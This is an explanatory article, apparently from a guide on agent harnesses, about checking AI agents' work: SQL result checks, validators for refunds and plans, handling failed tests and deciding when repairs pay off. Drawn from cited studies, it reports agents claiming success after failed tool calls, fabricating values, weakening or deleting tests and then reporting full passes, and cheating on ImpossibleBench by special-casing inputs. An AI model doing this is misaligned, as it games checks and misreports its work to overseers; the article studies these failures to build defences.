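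The drawback of that caution is that the rules check for pieces of SQL, not the values the query returns. In the example, any mention of 2023 satisfies the year rule, so the repaired query passes even though it filters by the year customers placed their orders and the question seems to be about when the orders shipped. The shop's faulty query would also pass, because the word "total" only requires a `SUM`. To test how much better rules could help, the researchers took a perfect list of requirements from each reference query. This fixed 15.7% of the remaining failures, which would raise the score to about 71%.

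The scores are uncertain. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of the questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of the benchmark. One question asks about enrollment in grades 1 through 12, but its reference query uses a column that also counts kindergarten. When Jin and Zhu corrected 100 questions from the larger set, one agent's score rose from 62% to 81%, and the agent moved from seventh place to first among 16. PV-SQL's lead of about five points over its best rival could grow or disappear on corrected questions.

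PV-SQL has no final check on whether the returned rows are plausible. Mishra and colleagues propose one for cases where no reference answer exists. It flags totals that are too large for the size of the tables, text where there should be a number, and results in which more than half the values are null. *SQLens* (2025) checks the query for warning signs, such as an inner query that returns several rows where the outer one expects a single value. A harness could also count rows before and after every join, which would flag the shop's mistake without a model.

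Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas*, use a model for this part. Before a query runs, the model checks whether its joins use suitable columns, whether its level of detail matches the question, and whether it removes duplicates in the right place. The last check covers the shop's problem. After the query runs, a model checks the first few rows and rejects clear contradictions, such as hundreds of individual tickets in answer to "how many tickets". This check is deliberately lenient and would probably pass a total of 280, which looks reasonable.

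The system also runs a chain of fixed checks in code. Removing them lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points and raised the average number of database runs per question from 1.2 to 2.8. The reduction in database runs from using the checks is convincing, but the accuracy figure is harder to interpret because the researchers count an answer as correct only if its query passes those same checks.

Another approach is to translate the query back into a question and compare that question with the original. In *Talk Less, Verify More*, Sun, Cai and Kok (2026) found that this raised accuracy on a sample of BIRD questions from 10.3% to 12.3%, while giving the model the execution results raised it to 15.0%. The models were small and old, so the gains may differ in size for larger, newer ones. Translating back would probably miss the repeated order too, since the faulty query reads like a request for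 the value of shipped orders.

### When the agent with more checks did worse

Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, tested whether such layers improve the answers. They built two agents on the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to answer questions about 8.6 million Chicago crime records. The simpler agent wrote a query, ran it once and summarized the result. The fuller agent added a filter that rejected irrelevant questions and a validator that ran `EXPLAIN` and returned any error to the model. The model had up to three attempts in total. The researchers ran each agent five times with each of four prompts, on 96 scored questions.

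| Prompt | Simpler agent correct | Fuller agent correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sentence | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| Detailed rules | 93.1% | 86.2% |
| Rules and one example | 91.9% | 86.7% |
| Rules and four examples | 91.5% | 87.5% |

The validator found 160 faulty queries across all the runs, and retrying produced a valid query every time. But 146 of those failures came from the one-sentence prompt, mostly because the model omitted the quotation marks around column names in capitals. The longer prompts contained a rule about this, and with them only 14 of 1,320 queries failed validation, which left little for retrying to fix.

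The filter rejected the same eight valid questions in every run, a false rejection rate of 8.3%, so the fuller agent could not score above 91.7% however good its queries were. The filter accepted only questions that contained both a word from a list of data terms and a phrase from a list of actions, such as "how many" or "list". "Which 5 districts (by name) have the highest number of arrests?" failed because neither "which" nor "highest" was on the list. All the scored questions were valid, so the study doesn't show whether the filter correctly rejects invalid ones.

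The two agents differ in two components, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrying. Rao and colleagues did not test an agent with the validator but without the filter. On the 88 questions that passed the filter, the fuller agent was right 94.7% of the time with the three longer prompts. The simpler agent's score on those questions could be anywhere from 91.5% to 100%, because the published totals don't show which questions it got wrong.

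The accuracy figures also depend on a model judge that nobody audited, although a strict comparison by code ranked the agents the same way with both the shortest and the longest prompt. All the simpler agent's runs came first, so a change in the model service partway through the experiment could have skewed the comparison.

The evidence for such a change is that a different kind of error disappeared partway through the fuller agent's runs, though the researchers hadn't changed their code. Both agents had often miscopied large numbers into their written answers. One query returned 2,158,897 arrests, and the answer gave 2,158,806. Of 849 answers that should have contained a single large number, only 47% repeated it exactly. The harness can catch this error by checking that every number in an answer appears in the query result or can be recalculated from it.

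Neither agent had a defence against valid queries with wrong results. There were about four to six of these per run, with every prompt.

### Writing down the expected result first

One of those wrong results might have been easy to catch. When asked for districts with no homicides, an agent reported 23, but the reference answer had 4. The database's table of districts has only 23 rows, so the result implied that no district had ever had a homicide. If the agent had first written that it expected fewer than 23, code could have rejected the answer.

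*Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) describes GATE, a system that writes down expectations to work out what a column means. One question is how many sprint races were won by at least five seconds. The column `final_time` might contain each driver's full time or the gap behind the winner. GATE records what the data should look like under each reading, then looks at a few rows. The winner's entry is 25:38.426 and the runner-up's is +1.430, so the column gives the gap for runners-up. An agent that had assumed full times might have subtracted one entry from the other.

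On 47 questions about real hospital records, GATE answered 55.2% correctly, compared with 42.9% for an ordinary ReAct agent using the same model. Running the ReAct agent six times and choosing one answer gave 51.1%, about two questions fewer than GATE, with slightly more model calls. GATE also reuses what it has learned and plans which uncertainty to resolve next, so the result is weak evidence that writing expectations down improves accuracy by itself.

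The habit costs little, though, and works with any tool that returns data. Before the call, the agent writes down whichever of these it can work out:

- **Shape:** Monthly sales for a year should have 12 rows. A list of orders should have one row per order.
- **Range:** An average order can't be larger than the largest order.
- **Total:** Sales by region should add up to the figure for the whole shop.

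Suppose an agent downloads a customer list from an outside service and gets exactly 100 names, which may look like a complete list. If the agent had first requested the total number of customers and recorded 2,340, the harness would detect that the download contained only the first page.

The expected result should come from a source that doesn't share the query's likely mistake. A second query with the same join will return 280 again, whereas querying the orders table alone returns 180. Last month's figure is also independent, but it only gives a rough range because sales can double. The agent should investigate any result outside that range. If the harness requires a match instead, the agent may keep changing the query until it returns the expected number.

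## Checking tool calls and plans with validators

An agent can easily rerun a faulty query, but a refund moves money, and the agent can't unsend a message. Actions like these usually have rules, such as a shop's time limit on returns. A validator can check a proposed action against those rules before the agent takes it, then check the records afterwards.

### One refund, four checks

Suppose a customer of the online shop writes, "Please refund the lamp from order 1042 and cancel order 1050." The lamp cost $19.99 and arrived 12 days ago, and the shop accepts returns for 30 days. The agent proposes the call `issue_refund(order="1042", item="lamp", cents=1999)`. In the rules below, `S` is the current state of the shop's records. Each line is a *predicate*, a statement that is either true or false.

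```
FORM (before the call)
    order and item are text
    cents is a whole number above 0

PRECONDITION (before the call)
    S.orders[order].customer == S.verified_customer
    item in S.orders[order].items
    S.today - S.orders[order].delivered <= 30 days
    S.refunded[order, item] + cents <= S.paid[order, item]

POSTCONDITION (after the call)
    S_after.refunded[order, item]
        == S_before.refunded[order, item] + cents

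COMPLETION (before the agent ends the task)
    S.refunded["1042", "lamp"] == 1999
    S.orders["1050"].status == "cancelled"
```

The form check examines only the call. It rejects `cents=19.99`, which a model might write if it gives the amount in dollars, but it accepts an order number that doesn't exist. The preconditions compare the call with the records. The last precondition prevents a double refund, because refunding another 1999 cents would bring the total above what the customer paid.

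The postcondition tests whether the call had its intended effect, and the completion check tests whether the customer got everything they asked for. Suppose the rounding error from the price task leads the agent to refund 1998 cents. The call's form is valid, the shop allows refunds below the price paid, and the record matches the amount in the call. Only the completion check catches the missing cent. It also catches an agent that refunds the lamp and forgets order 1050.

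Some rules concern the conversation rather than the records. If the agent must describe the refund and wait for the user to agree, the order table can't show whether it did. *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out this limit in an earlier system, ToolGuard, whose automatically written Python checks don't have access to the chat history. A shop can avoid the problem with a "Confirm refund" button that records the answer. Otherwise, a model has to read the conversation to check whether the agent followed the rule.

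A completion check also needs a list of what the customer requested, made before the agent starts work. *PolicyGuide* (2026) tracks several open requests across a conversation and guides the agent through the steps that the policy requires for each. It reports that the share of tasks solved in all four attempts rose by an average of 20 points.

Even carefully built completion checks can be too lenient. *Veritas* (2026) examined the official checks for 146 tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's written policy. The checks for 89 tasks rejected every near-miss, such as a run that skipped a required step. The checks for another 33 accepted at least one near-miss, though they rejected a run that did nothing. Developers can test their own checks in the same way, by removing one step at a time from a correct run and seeing whether the check rejects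 the altered run.

### Reading the result back from the system

After the call, the agent will probably tell the customer that the refund is done. This is only the model's output, and it may be false. In examples from *HINTBench* (2026), an agent says it sent an email after the email tool returned a failure, or says it submitted an order that is still a draft.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this *false success*. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone apps, it accounted for 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signalled completion. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89% within each benchmark.

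The tool's reply is better evidence, but it can be wrong too. In one test from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted an Amazon return, received a forged success message, and finished without checking the order's status. Real systems rarely forge replies, but a payment company's "success" may mean only that it has received the request.

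Agents can also go wrong when a tool fails and its response doesn't make that clear. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools failed made up a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the response explicitly reported the failure. A harness should therefore label every failure plainly, even when the tool returns only a blank.

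The harness itself should test the postcondition by looking up the refund with a separate, read-only query. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends three possible verdicts: true, false and unknown. The harness needs "unknown" because some records take time to update. If it treats a pending refund as a failed one, the agent may issue it again. The precondition against double refunds won't prevent this, because the record doesn't show the first refund yet. The harness should wait and read the record again, and its log of outside actions should include pending refunds.

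*ToolGate* (2026) writes the rules for each tool as {*P*} tool {*Q*}, a notation from program verification. If *P* holds before the tool runs, *Q* must hold afterwards. The system updates its record of the state only when *Q* holds, so later steps can't rely on, for example, a refund that never happened.

### JevAct: turning a policy into checks

*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, which uses code to check the records and a model to check the conversation. The work begins before any customer arrives, when Claude Opus 4.6 reads the company's policy. For each tool that changes a record, it writes:

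- yes-or-no questions about the call and the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the details
- a Boolean rule that combines the answers
- a Python function that compares the proposed call with earlier tool results

The airline policy shows why the answers need a rule to combine them. Customers can cancel a booking if any one of four conditions is met: they booked in the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or their insurance covers the reason. A validator that required all four would reject nearly every valid cancellation. The Python function calculates the hours since booking because the model that answers the questions is bad at arithmetic.

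The first version of the code had bugs. For example, it could treat the error message "User not found" as a customer's record. The researchers ran the code on logged calls and gave Claude up to 16 of the flagged calls so that it could fix any mistakes in the code. On Airline tasks held out from this process, false alarms fell from 11.3% of correct calls to 1.4%. The researchers also dropped any question that flagged more than 10% of a tool's logged calls, because they assumed that real violations are rare.

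During a conversation, the harness intercepts two kinds of proposal, one of which is a call that changes a record. The Python function checks the call first, and then Kev-27B, a model that outputs probabilities for fixed answers instead of text, answers the questions. An answer counts as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. If the function finds a violation or the rule is false, the harness discards the call and reports to the agent what failed.

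The other kind is a *hand-off*, in which the agent transfers the customer to a person or says that nothing more can be done. Kev checks the conversation against a list of troubleshooting steps. For example, an agent helping someone whose phone has no data connection should ask whether they are travelling before it gives up.

The agent may revise a rejected change twice and a rejected hand-off once. After that, the harness carries out the next proposal without checking it. This keeps the conversation moving, but a bad refund could go through if the agent keeps proposing it.

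The researchers compared agents with and without JevAct, running each task three times. They tested eleven models, but not every model on every benchmark. Agents change bookings in τ²-bench's Airline tasks and help customers fix their phones in its Telecom tasks. BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, has no written policy, so JevAct used only generic checks there, such as whether the user had requested the action.

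| Benchmark | Models | Tasks solved in all three runs | Tasks solved in at least one run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telecom | 8 | 8 rose; average +16.9 points | 8 rose; average +16.0 points |
| BFCL | 9 | 9 rose; average +3.2 points | 4 rose, 5 fell; average +0.5 points |
| Airline | 6 | 4 rose, 2 fell; average +3.0 points | 4 rose, 1 fell, 1 unchanged; average +5.0 points |

The largest gain in consistency was on Telecom, where the share of tasks Opus 4.6 solved in all three runs rose from 39.5% to 80.7% with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. When gpt-oss-120b played the customer instead, the gain disappeared, with a change of −1.8 points (95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4).

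### Why the Airline results were mixed

The hand-off check looks for agents giving up too early, which is how Telecom agents mostly fail. On Airline, it flagged 26% of the hand-offs in conversations that had otherwise succeeded, so the researchers turned it off there. The only remaining check for Airline, on record changes, rarely intervened with some of the stronger agents. It sent back about one call in every 12 runs for Opus 4.6 and one in every 33 for Qwen3.8-27B.

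Of 260 labelled Airline calls, 101 were wrong, but 42 of those broke none of the policy rules covered by the compiled questions. The questions didn't check what the customer had asked for, so an agent could cancel the wrong booking and still pass if that booking was eligible for cancellation. Kev's answers alone caught 32 of the 101 wrong calls (a false acceptance rate of 68%) and flagged 2 of the 159 correct ones (a false rejection rate of about 1%).

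The code seems to have contributed more than the model. In a single trial with GPT-4.1 as the agent, success was 50% without JevAct, 57% with Kev's questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. Sending every change back once, whether right or wrong, left success at 50%.

This wasn't true of every agent. In another experiment, gpt-oss-120b improved just as much when the harness sent back every change, or a random selection of changes, as when it used the full set of checks. The agent apparently benefited from a second look at its changes, whether or not a check had flagged them.

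Airline also has only 50 tasks, so each is worth 2 points. The declines in the table amount to one or two tasks per model and may be due to chance.

### Checking a plan level by level

JevAct checks each call separately, so it could approve every step of a plan that doesn't work as a whole. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, borrow a solution from software engineering, where each stage of design has a matching stage of testing. Applied to the refund, the pairs would be:

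| Level of specification | Paired verifier | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The request | Acceptance check on the final result | The shop has refunded the lamp and cancelled order 1050 |
| The plan | Integration check on how the results fit together | The refund uses the order that the lookup step found |
| One step | Unit check on one result | The record shows a refund of 1999 cents |

If a unit check fails, the agent repeats one step, but if an integration check fails, it has to change the plan. When a level of checking has used up its attempts, the run stops and reports which level failed.

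Afoud and Wu's pilot included only the acceptance and unit checks. It used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and five questions that each required four linked lookups. They compared five versions of the agent across 47 runs. The two versions without verification, one of which had a planner, never answered. Ten of their 20 runs had a 12-step limit and reached it. In the other ten, which had no limit, the agents called the same tool until the model's provider refused more requests. A verified agent without a planner attempted each question twice, and its second attempts exactly repeated its first. It answered four of the five questions correctly and declined to answer the other.

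The pilot shows that the verified agent could stop for a stated reason, but it provides little evidence about accuracy because no run produced a confident wrong answer for the verifiers to catch. The improvement in stopping may not have come from verification. The verified agents also had a safeguard that answered repeated calls from memory and added a warning, which might have ended the loops by itself.

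In one failed run, the agent's second step returned a person's name, and its third asked who had explored the east coast of that "region". Each result passed its unit check, but there was no integration check to compare the steps. A validator could have compared the two types, person and region, and rejected the combination without using a model. A model judge that reviewed plans was not an adequate substitute, because it rejected all five plans it saw for not guaranteeing what a search would return, which no plan can do.

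*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks how a workflow's steps fit together before it runs. A model writes preconditions and postconditions for each step. Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, then tests whether earlier steps establish everything later steps need. If refunding an item requires a verified customer, a workflow that never verifies the customer fails the check.

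The proof assumes that each step meets its postconditions. After a run, Lean4Agent checks this against the actual results, using Lean or Python, or a model judge where neither can decide. In one software run, it traced the failure to a step that had marked a fix as verified while tests were still failing.

Workflows that passed the advance check solved 58.3% of 50 hard software tasks, averaged over five models, compared with 43.5% for those that failed it. Each group had only three workflows, so one unusually good or bad design could account for much of the difference.

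### Where the rules come from

Rules can come from a company's policy, a tool's documentation or past accidents, but someone has to turn them into predicates. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for this. A rule for large refunds might look like this:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check
    amount_over(10000)
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The *trigger* is the event that activates the rule, here a proposed refund. Unlike the preconditions above, the *predicate* after `check` is true when there may be a problem and the harness should intervene. The *enforcement* is what happens when the predicate is true, here requiring a person to approve any refund over $100. The harness could also stop the agent, carry out a preset action or ask the model to reconsider. Testing the predicates takes a few milliseconds.

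In AgentSpec's tests, a simulated household robot constrained by handwritten rules carried out none of the hazardous tasks. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set, so the result doesn't show how well such rules handle risks they weren't written for. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules, some were too narrow and others too broad. One set protected only the sensitive files mentioned in its examples and missed similar ones. A rule meant to prevent spills banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant.

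Models also struggle to translate longer descriptions into formal rules. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, cite a benchmark in which only 24.8–34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Short predicates may be easier. When people reviewed the 1,460 predicates that a model had written for Lean4Agent, they found errors in 36 (2.5%), of which 34 were too permissive.

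Developers should test rules on calls that ought to fail, because few customers complain about a refund they shouldn't have received. Examples include a refund on day 31 when the limit is 30 days, a refund on someone else's order and a second refund for the same item. Testing the rules on logged calls that were correct will reveal which rules are too strict.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that a missing rule allowed. A customer in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, didn't want to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345, and the tool accepted this as identification. A precondition requiring the name and zip code to appear in the customer's messages would have blocked the call. The researchers propose a similar rule, that every identifier must come from an earlier tool result. Taken literally, though, this rule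 would also reject an order number the customer had typed.

### The price of blocking valid actions

AgentSpec's hand-written rules lowered the robot's success on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. In Sah and colleagues' experiments, which used a model as the verifier, planning and verification multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking calls, but the agents completed at most about 5% of tasks without breaking a rule, because they seldom found a permitted way to finish after a rejection. Both agents were small models, and larger ones may recover better.

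One way to avoid blocking valid actions is to block an action only when the check can't be wrong. Althoubi (2026) applied this to shell commands in *Look Before You Leap*. Two exact checks, for valid syntax and for whether the program exists, caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. A third check compared each command's options with the program's help text. It raised the share caught to 95.8% but also flagged 7.0% of valid commands, because help texts are incomplete. Althoubi therefore lets the exact checks block a command, while the third only warns the agent.

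If 2% of an agent's commands were invalid, nearly four in five flags from the three checks combined would be false alarms. If every flag blocked the command, the agent would spend much of its time fixing commands that already worked.

The refund rules divide in the same way. The 30-day limit and the ban on double refunds depend on recorded facts, so the validator can block any call that breaks them. Whether "I guess that's fine" counts as confirmation is open to interpretation, so the agent should ask the customer again.

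## What to do after a failed check

Suppose an agent has changed `parse_price` to return cents, and three tests now fail:

```
test_price_keeps_last_cent   assert 1998 == 1999
test_five_dollars            assert 500 == 5
test_catalogue_prices        ConnectionRefusedError
```

Before repairing anything after a failed check, the agent or the harness has to find out whether the step, the check or the environment caused the failure. Suppose a developer asks for prices in cents, and the agent's `parse_price` function fails three tests. The first failure comes from a mistake in the agent's code, but the second test still checks for dollars, and the third could not connect to the shop's database. If the agent tries to fix all three by editing `parse_price`, it will probably break a function that is nearly right.

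### Telling the three apart

The harness can start by running the failed tests on the last accepted version of the code, as it would for a flaky test. The database test used to pass on that version and now gives a connection error there too, so the edit didn't cause the failure. The dollar test is harder to diagnose because it passes on the old code and fails on the new code, as a correct test would if the edit had broken something. To see that the test is wrong, someone has to compare it with the developer's request for whole cents, which agrees with 1999 and contradicts 5.

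Environment faults are common in some kinds of work. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) analysed 300 reports from a system of agents that wrote and repaired tests for a large business application. Page-loading timeouts or similar problems appeared in 40% of the reports, and the browser had closed unexpectedly in 16%. The code may still be faulty when a timeout occurs, because the average failing report contained 2.3 different kinds of failure. When the harness recognises an environment error, such as a refused connection, it should wait and then rerun the test on the unchanged code. If it calls the model first, the model may change code that was fine.

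Other environment faults produce no error message. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark that injects ten types of fault into five agent systems. One type is corrupted tool output, which can carry through a long run and produce a wrong answer that looks like bad reasoning. The benchmark matches faulty runs with fault-free runs on the same input for comparison. A harness can make a similar comparison by including a few calls with known answers. If a dummy product that always costs $5.00 comes back at $50, the fault is probably in the environment, and the agent should stop repairing its code.

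A failed test is weaker evidence if the agent wrote it. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents added features to a project in stages, and hidden tests scored each stage. Among attempts at the same stage, the hidden tests passed 52.9% of the time when the agent's own tests ended up passing and 47.9% when they ended up failing. Some of the agents' tests covered the right behavior but expected the wrong result.

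A model judge's objections need sorting too. UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of course slides, has the reviewing model label each finding as a problem with the premise, the quality of the work, or tooling outside the agent's workspace. The agent must answer every finding exactly once and can dispute a finding if it has evidence. In the slides' example, the reviewer objects that no test covers two companies with the same user number. The agent points to a test that creates user 7 at both companies and fails on the old code. The reviewer verifies this in the next round, so the agent doesn't overrule the finding itself.

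Developers can look for some contradictions before the agent starts. *SpecGuard* (2026) formalizes a coding task's description and tests, and if they can't both be satisfied, it produces a machine-checked proof of the conflict in the proof language Lean. For example, the description might ask for an amount in cents while a test requires dollars. However, the proof applies only to the formal versions, so a mistranslated description could lead to a valid proof of a conflict that doesn't exist in the original task.

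### Why the agent shouldn't edit the check

Locking the test files is the usual defence during code repair, but Lee's agents had to be able to edit tests because repairing them was their job. In one case, a test required a value to equal 5, and after several failures the system rewrote the test to accept any value that wasn't zero or empty. In the price task, this would be like replacing `assert parse_price("19.99") == 1999` with `assert parse_price("19.99")`, which would pass even if the function returned the wrong answer 1998. In another case, the system deleted a test on its seventh retry and then reported that 100% of the remaining tests had passed.

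Lee's system passed all its remaining tests in seven of ten groups, but two of those seven were the groups with the weakened and deleted tests. Counting those two as failures lowers the success rate from 70% to 50%. Lee recommends that the harness compare the tests before and after each repair, and send any weaker assertion or drop in the number of tests to a person for review. The agent may be right that a test is wrong, but it usually has less information than the developer about the test's purpose, and an easier test would help it pass.

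In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied this temptation by making tests wrong on purpose. They changed one expected value in some tasks and added a test that contradicted an existing one in others, so an agent could pass only by violating the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if a test conflicted with it. On software tasks with one altered test, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input, or returned an object programmed to count as equal to anything.

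Making the test files read-only stopped agents from editing the tests but not from cheating in other ways. Letting agents quit worked better for some models. In the main experiment, the prompt told agents to stop when they found a faulty test, but the harness made them use a fixed number of turns. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

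Those models are more than a year old, and newer agents seem to take such shortcuts less often. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent setups small repositories, each with a right solution and a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs, most setups never took the shortcut while also reporting the job as done. Some did give in to users, however. When a user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted, Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six replies, and Claude Code did so in none. The sample is small, but the result is a reason for the harness to attach the conflicting text whenever it asks a person about a suspect test.

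### What to tell the agent

If the step is at fault, the agent often won't realize it without help. In *FeatureArc*, agents that got one stage wrong failed to notice the error in 94.9% of the stages that followed. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. The errors they noticed may have been the easier ones to fix, but a repair rate of about two in three still suggests that being aware of an error helps agents fix it.

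Ray and Goyal used their text adventure games to test what the message to the agent should contain. Each of the 50 games had three rooms, four objects and a goal that took two steps. The model had its usual four calls to find a winning plan of up to four commands.

In one game, the model planned to go east, open the chest and take the spork. The chest was already open, so the second command was invalid. The game numbers commands from zero, so its error was "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state". The fullest feedback also included the rejected command, `open chest`, and 12 commands that were valid at that point, including one for taking the spork from the chest. The model used that command in its next plan and won.

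| Feedback after a failed plan | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Games won, Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The game's own error | 28% | 16% |
| Location and rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| Location, rejected command and valid alternatives, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same three, in JSON | 72% | 58% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the alternatives. Using JSON instead of prose didn't meaningfully increase the number of games won, though it slightly reduced the number of calls. Telling the model where the plan had failed also made little difference, but the game's error message already gave the position of the bad command, so the experiment doesn't show that locations are useless. In a large codebase, the file and line of a failed assertion can save the agent a long search.

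Both models were small, and the games were so short that a list of 12 valid commands may well have included the winning move. A test suite can't supply a similar list of correct versions of `parse_price`. Ray and Goyal recommend that a validator report the location, the observed value and the expected value when these are available, without guessing. For the rounding bug, it would report the line number, the observed value 1998 and the expected value 1999.

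Many other validators can list alternatives. A database can return the names of the columns that exist, and a refund tool can return the items in an order. But a valid alternative isn't necessarily the right one. Suppose the tool rejects a refund for "lamp" because order 1042 contains a desk lamp and a floor lamp. The tool should return both names. Either would pass the check, so the agent should ask the customer which lamp to refund.

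A harness that allows many retries also needs to give the model new information. Ray and Goyal raised the limit from four calls to eight on 15 of the games. Neither model won any more games when it saw only the game's own error. With the alternatives, Llama went from 9 wins to 11 and Qwen from 11 to 12. For code, new information could be the value of a variable just before the failure, a relevant log, or a smaller input that triggers the same bug.

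### When another repair is worth the risk

A repair can break work that was right, and after a noisy check the harness doesn't know whether the work was right. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, weigh the two risks with three probabilities:

- *b* is the probability that the current work is right.
- *α* is the probability that a repair fixes wrong work.
- *β* is the probability that a repair breaks right work.

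After a repair, the work is right if it was right and survived, or if it was wrong and the repair fixed it. The new probability is *b*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *b*)*α*. Subtracting *b* gives the expected gain:

(1 − *b*)*α* − *bβ*

On average, a repair helps when *b* is below *α*/(*α* + *β*), makes no difference at that value, and does harm above it. Zhang's formula for revision has the same form, but it uses a model's average accuracy on a benchmark instead of *b*, which describes one piece of work and changes as evidence comes in.

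If *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 0.1, the boundary is 0.8. Work with a 50% chance of being right improves to 65% after a repair, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. Work with a 90% chance drops to 85%. Further blind repairs move both towards 80% but never raise the first above it.

*b* should be the probability that the step is correct given that it failed the check, which can be surprisingly high. Suppose an agent gets 97 steps in 100 right, roughly the rate Rahman and colleagues found after a correct step in software. The verifier from the earlier example, which fails 75% of wrong steps and 10% of correct ones, would reject 9.7 correct steps for every 2.25 wrong ones, so a rejected step would still be right 81% of the time. With the *α* and *β* above, an immediate repair would do slightly more harm than good.

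A second opinion is more useful here than a repair. If another verifier of the same quality, with independent errors, also rejects the step, the probability that the step is right falls to 37%, and a repair is clearly worthwhile. If the agent gets 20% of its steps wrong, one rejection is enough to justify a repair, because it lowers that probability to 35%.

Rerunning a deterministic test gives the same result, so it adds no new evidence, but such tests are often reliable enough not to need a second check. If a test almost never fails correct code, *b* is close to zero after a failure, and the agent risks little by attempting a repair. The formula matters more for model judges and other verifiers that often reject good work.

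VRR-Stop, a method by Wu and colleagues, automates this calculation. A model judge votes eight times on each version of the work. The method estimates the judge's error rates from repeated votes, and *α* and *β* from up to 300 labelled examples of work before and after a repair. It updates *b* after each round of votes and starts another repair only if the expected gain is positive.

### A test in which repair did damage

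The main test of VRR-Stop deliberately made repair risky. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, answered 500 school maths problems, judged its own answers and repaired them. When it repaired an answer, the researchers gave it an altered copy of the problem, while the judge still saw the original. In one problem, a charge that applied every 10 minutes became a charge every 17 minutes. The model's first answer, $75, was right but got only four of the judge's eight votes. The repair changed it to $40, which was wrong but got six votes.

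| Policy | Correct final answers | Average number of repairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| Repair until most votes accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Repair until at least seven of eight votes accept | 56.2% | 1.92 |
| Always repair once | 24.6% | 1 |
| Always repair five times | 11.6% | 5 |
| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 0.72 |

VRR-Stop was not clearly better than never repairing answers. Its lead was 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to +4.8. It led an ordinary loop that stops at a majority by 3.2 points. Wu and colleagues emphasize its 60.6-point lead over five repairs, but that policy keeps repairing even when all eight votes accept the answer, which few real verification loops would do.

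Requiring seven votes instead of a majority to accept an answer lowered accuracy by almost 13 points, because it sent more right answers to a repairer that usually made them wrong. A developer who responds to bad output by making the judge stricter could lower accuracy in the same way.

Real agents can also receive a mismatched prompt, for example when one agent passes a garbled question to another. Five forced repairs also lowered accuracy in two settings that Wu and colleagues don't list as mismatched, from 79.8% to 15.0% on harder maths problems and from 81.2% to 37.2% on single function calls. All the models in the study had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and a leading model would probably change far fewer right answers to wrong ones.

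Repair worked well when Qwen2.5-3B received the correct problem. The first round fixed 41.5% of wrong answers and broke only 2% of right ones, which puts the boundary at 0.95. Five forced repairs raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, compared with 84.5% for VRR-Stop, which stopped earlier. Most of the benefit came early. By the fifth round, repair fixed only 3.2% of wrong answers, probably because the easy errors were gone.

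So *α* and *β* don't stay fixed, although VRR-Stop assumes they roughly do. They also changed in the mismatched test. With the first round's rates, the formula predicts accuracy under constant repair would settle at about 29%, but it fell to 11.6%, so the later repairs must have gone worse than the first. A harness that relies on the formula should measure the rates separately for each round.

### Keeping the best earlier version

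VRR-Stop fails when its judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. When Llama 3 8B judged its own answers in the mismatched setting, it accepted 39% of the right answers and 36% of the wrong ones. VRR-Stop's estimate of the acceptance rate was about right for wrong answers but was about 92% for right answers, and it kept triggering repairs. Only 22.3% of the final answers were correct, compared with 80.3% without repair.

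For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose a simpler rule called VRR-Guard. The harness keeps the first version unless a later one gets at least five more votes out of eight. At the end, it returns the version it kept, not the latest one. A first version with four or more votes can never be replaced, because a later one would need at least nine, so the guard would have kept the $75 answer. With the Llama judge, VRR-Guard got 79.3% of the answers right, close to the result with no repair. In the setting where repair worked well, it reached only 81.0%, because it rejected many good repairs.

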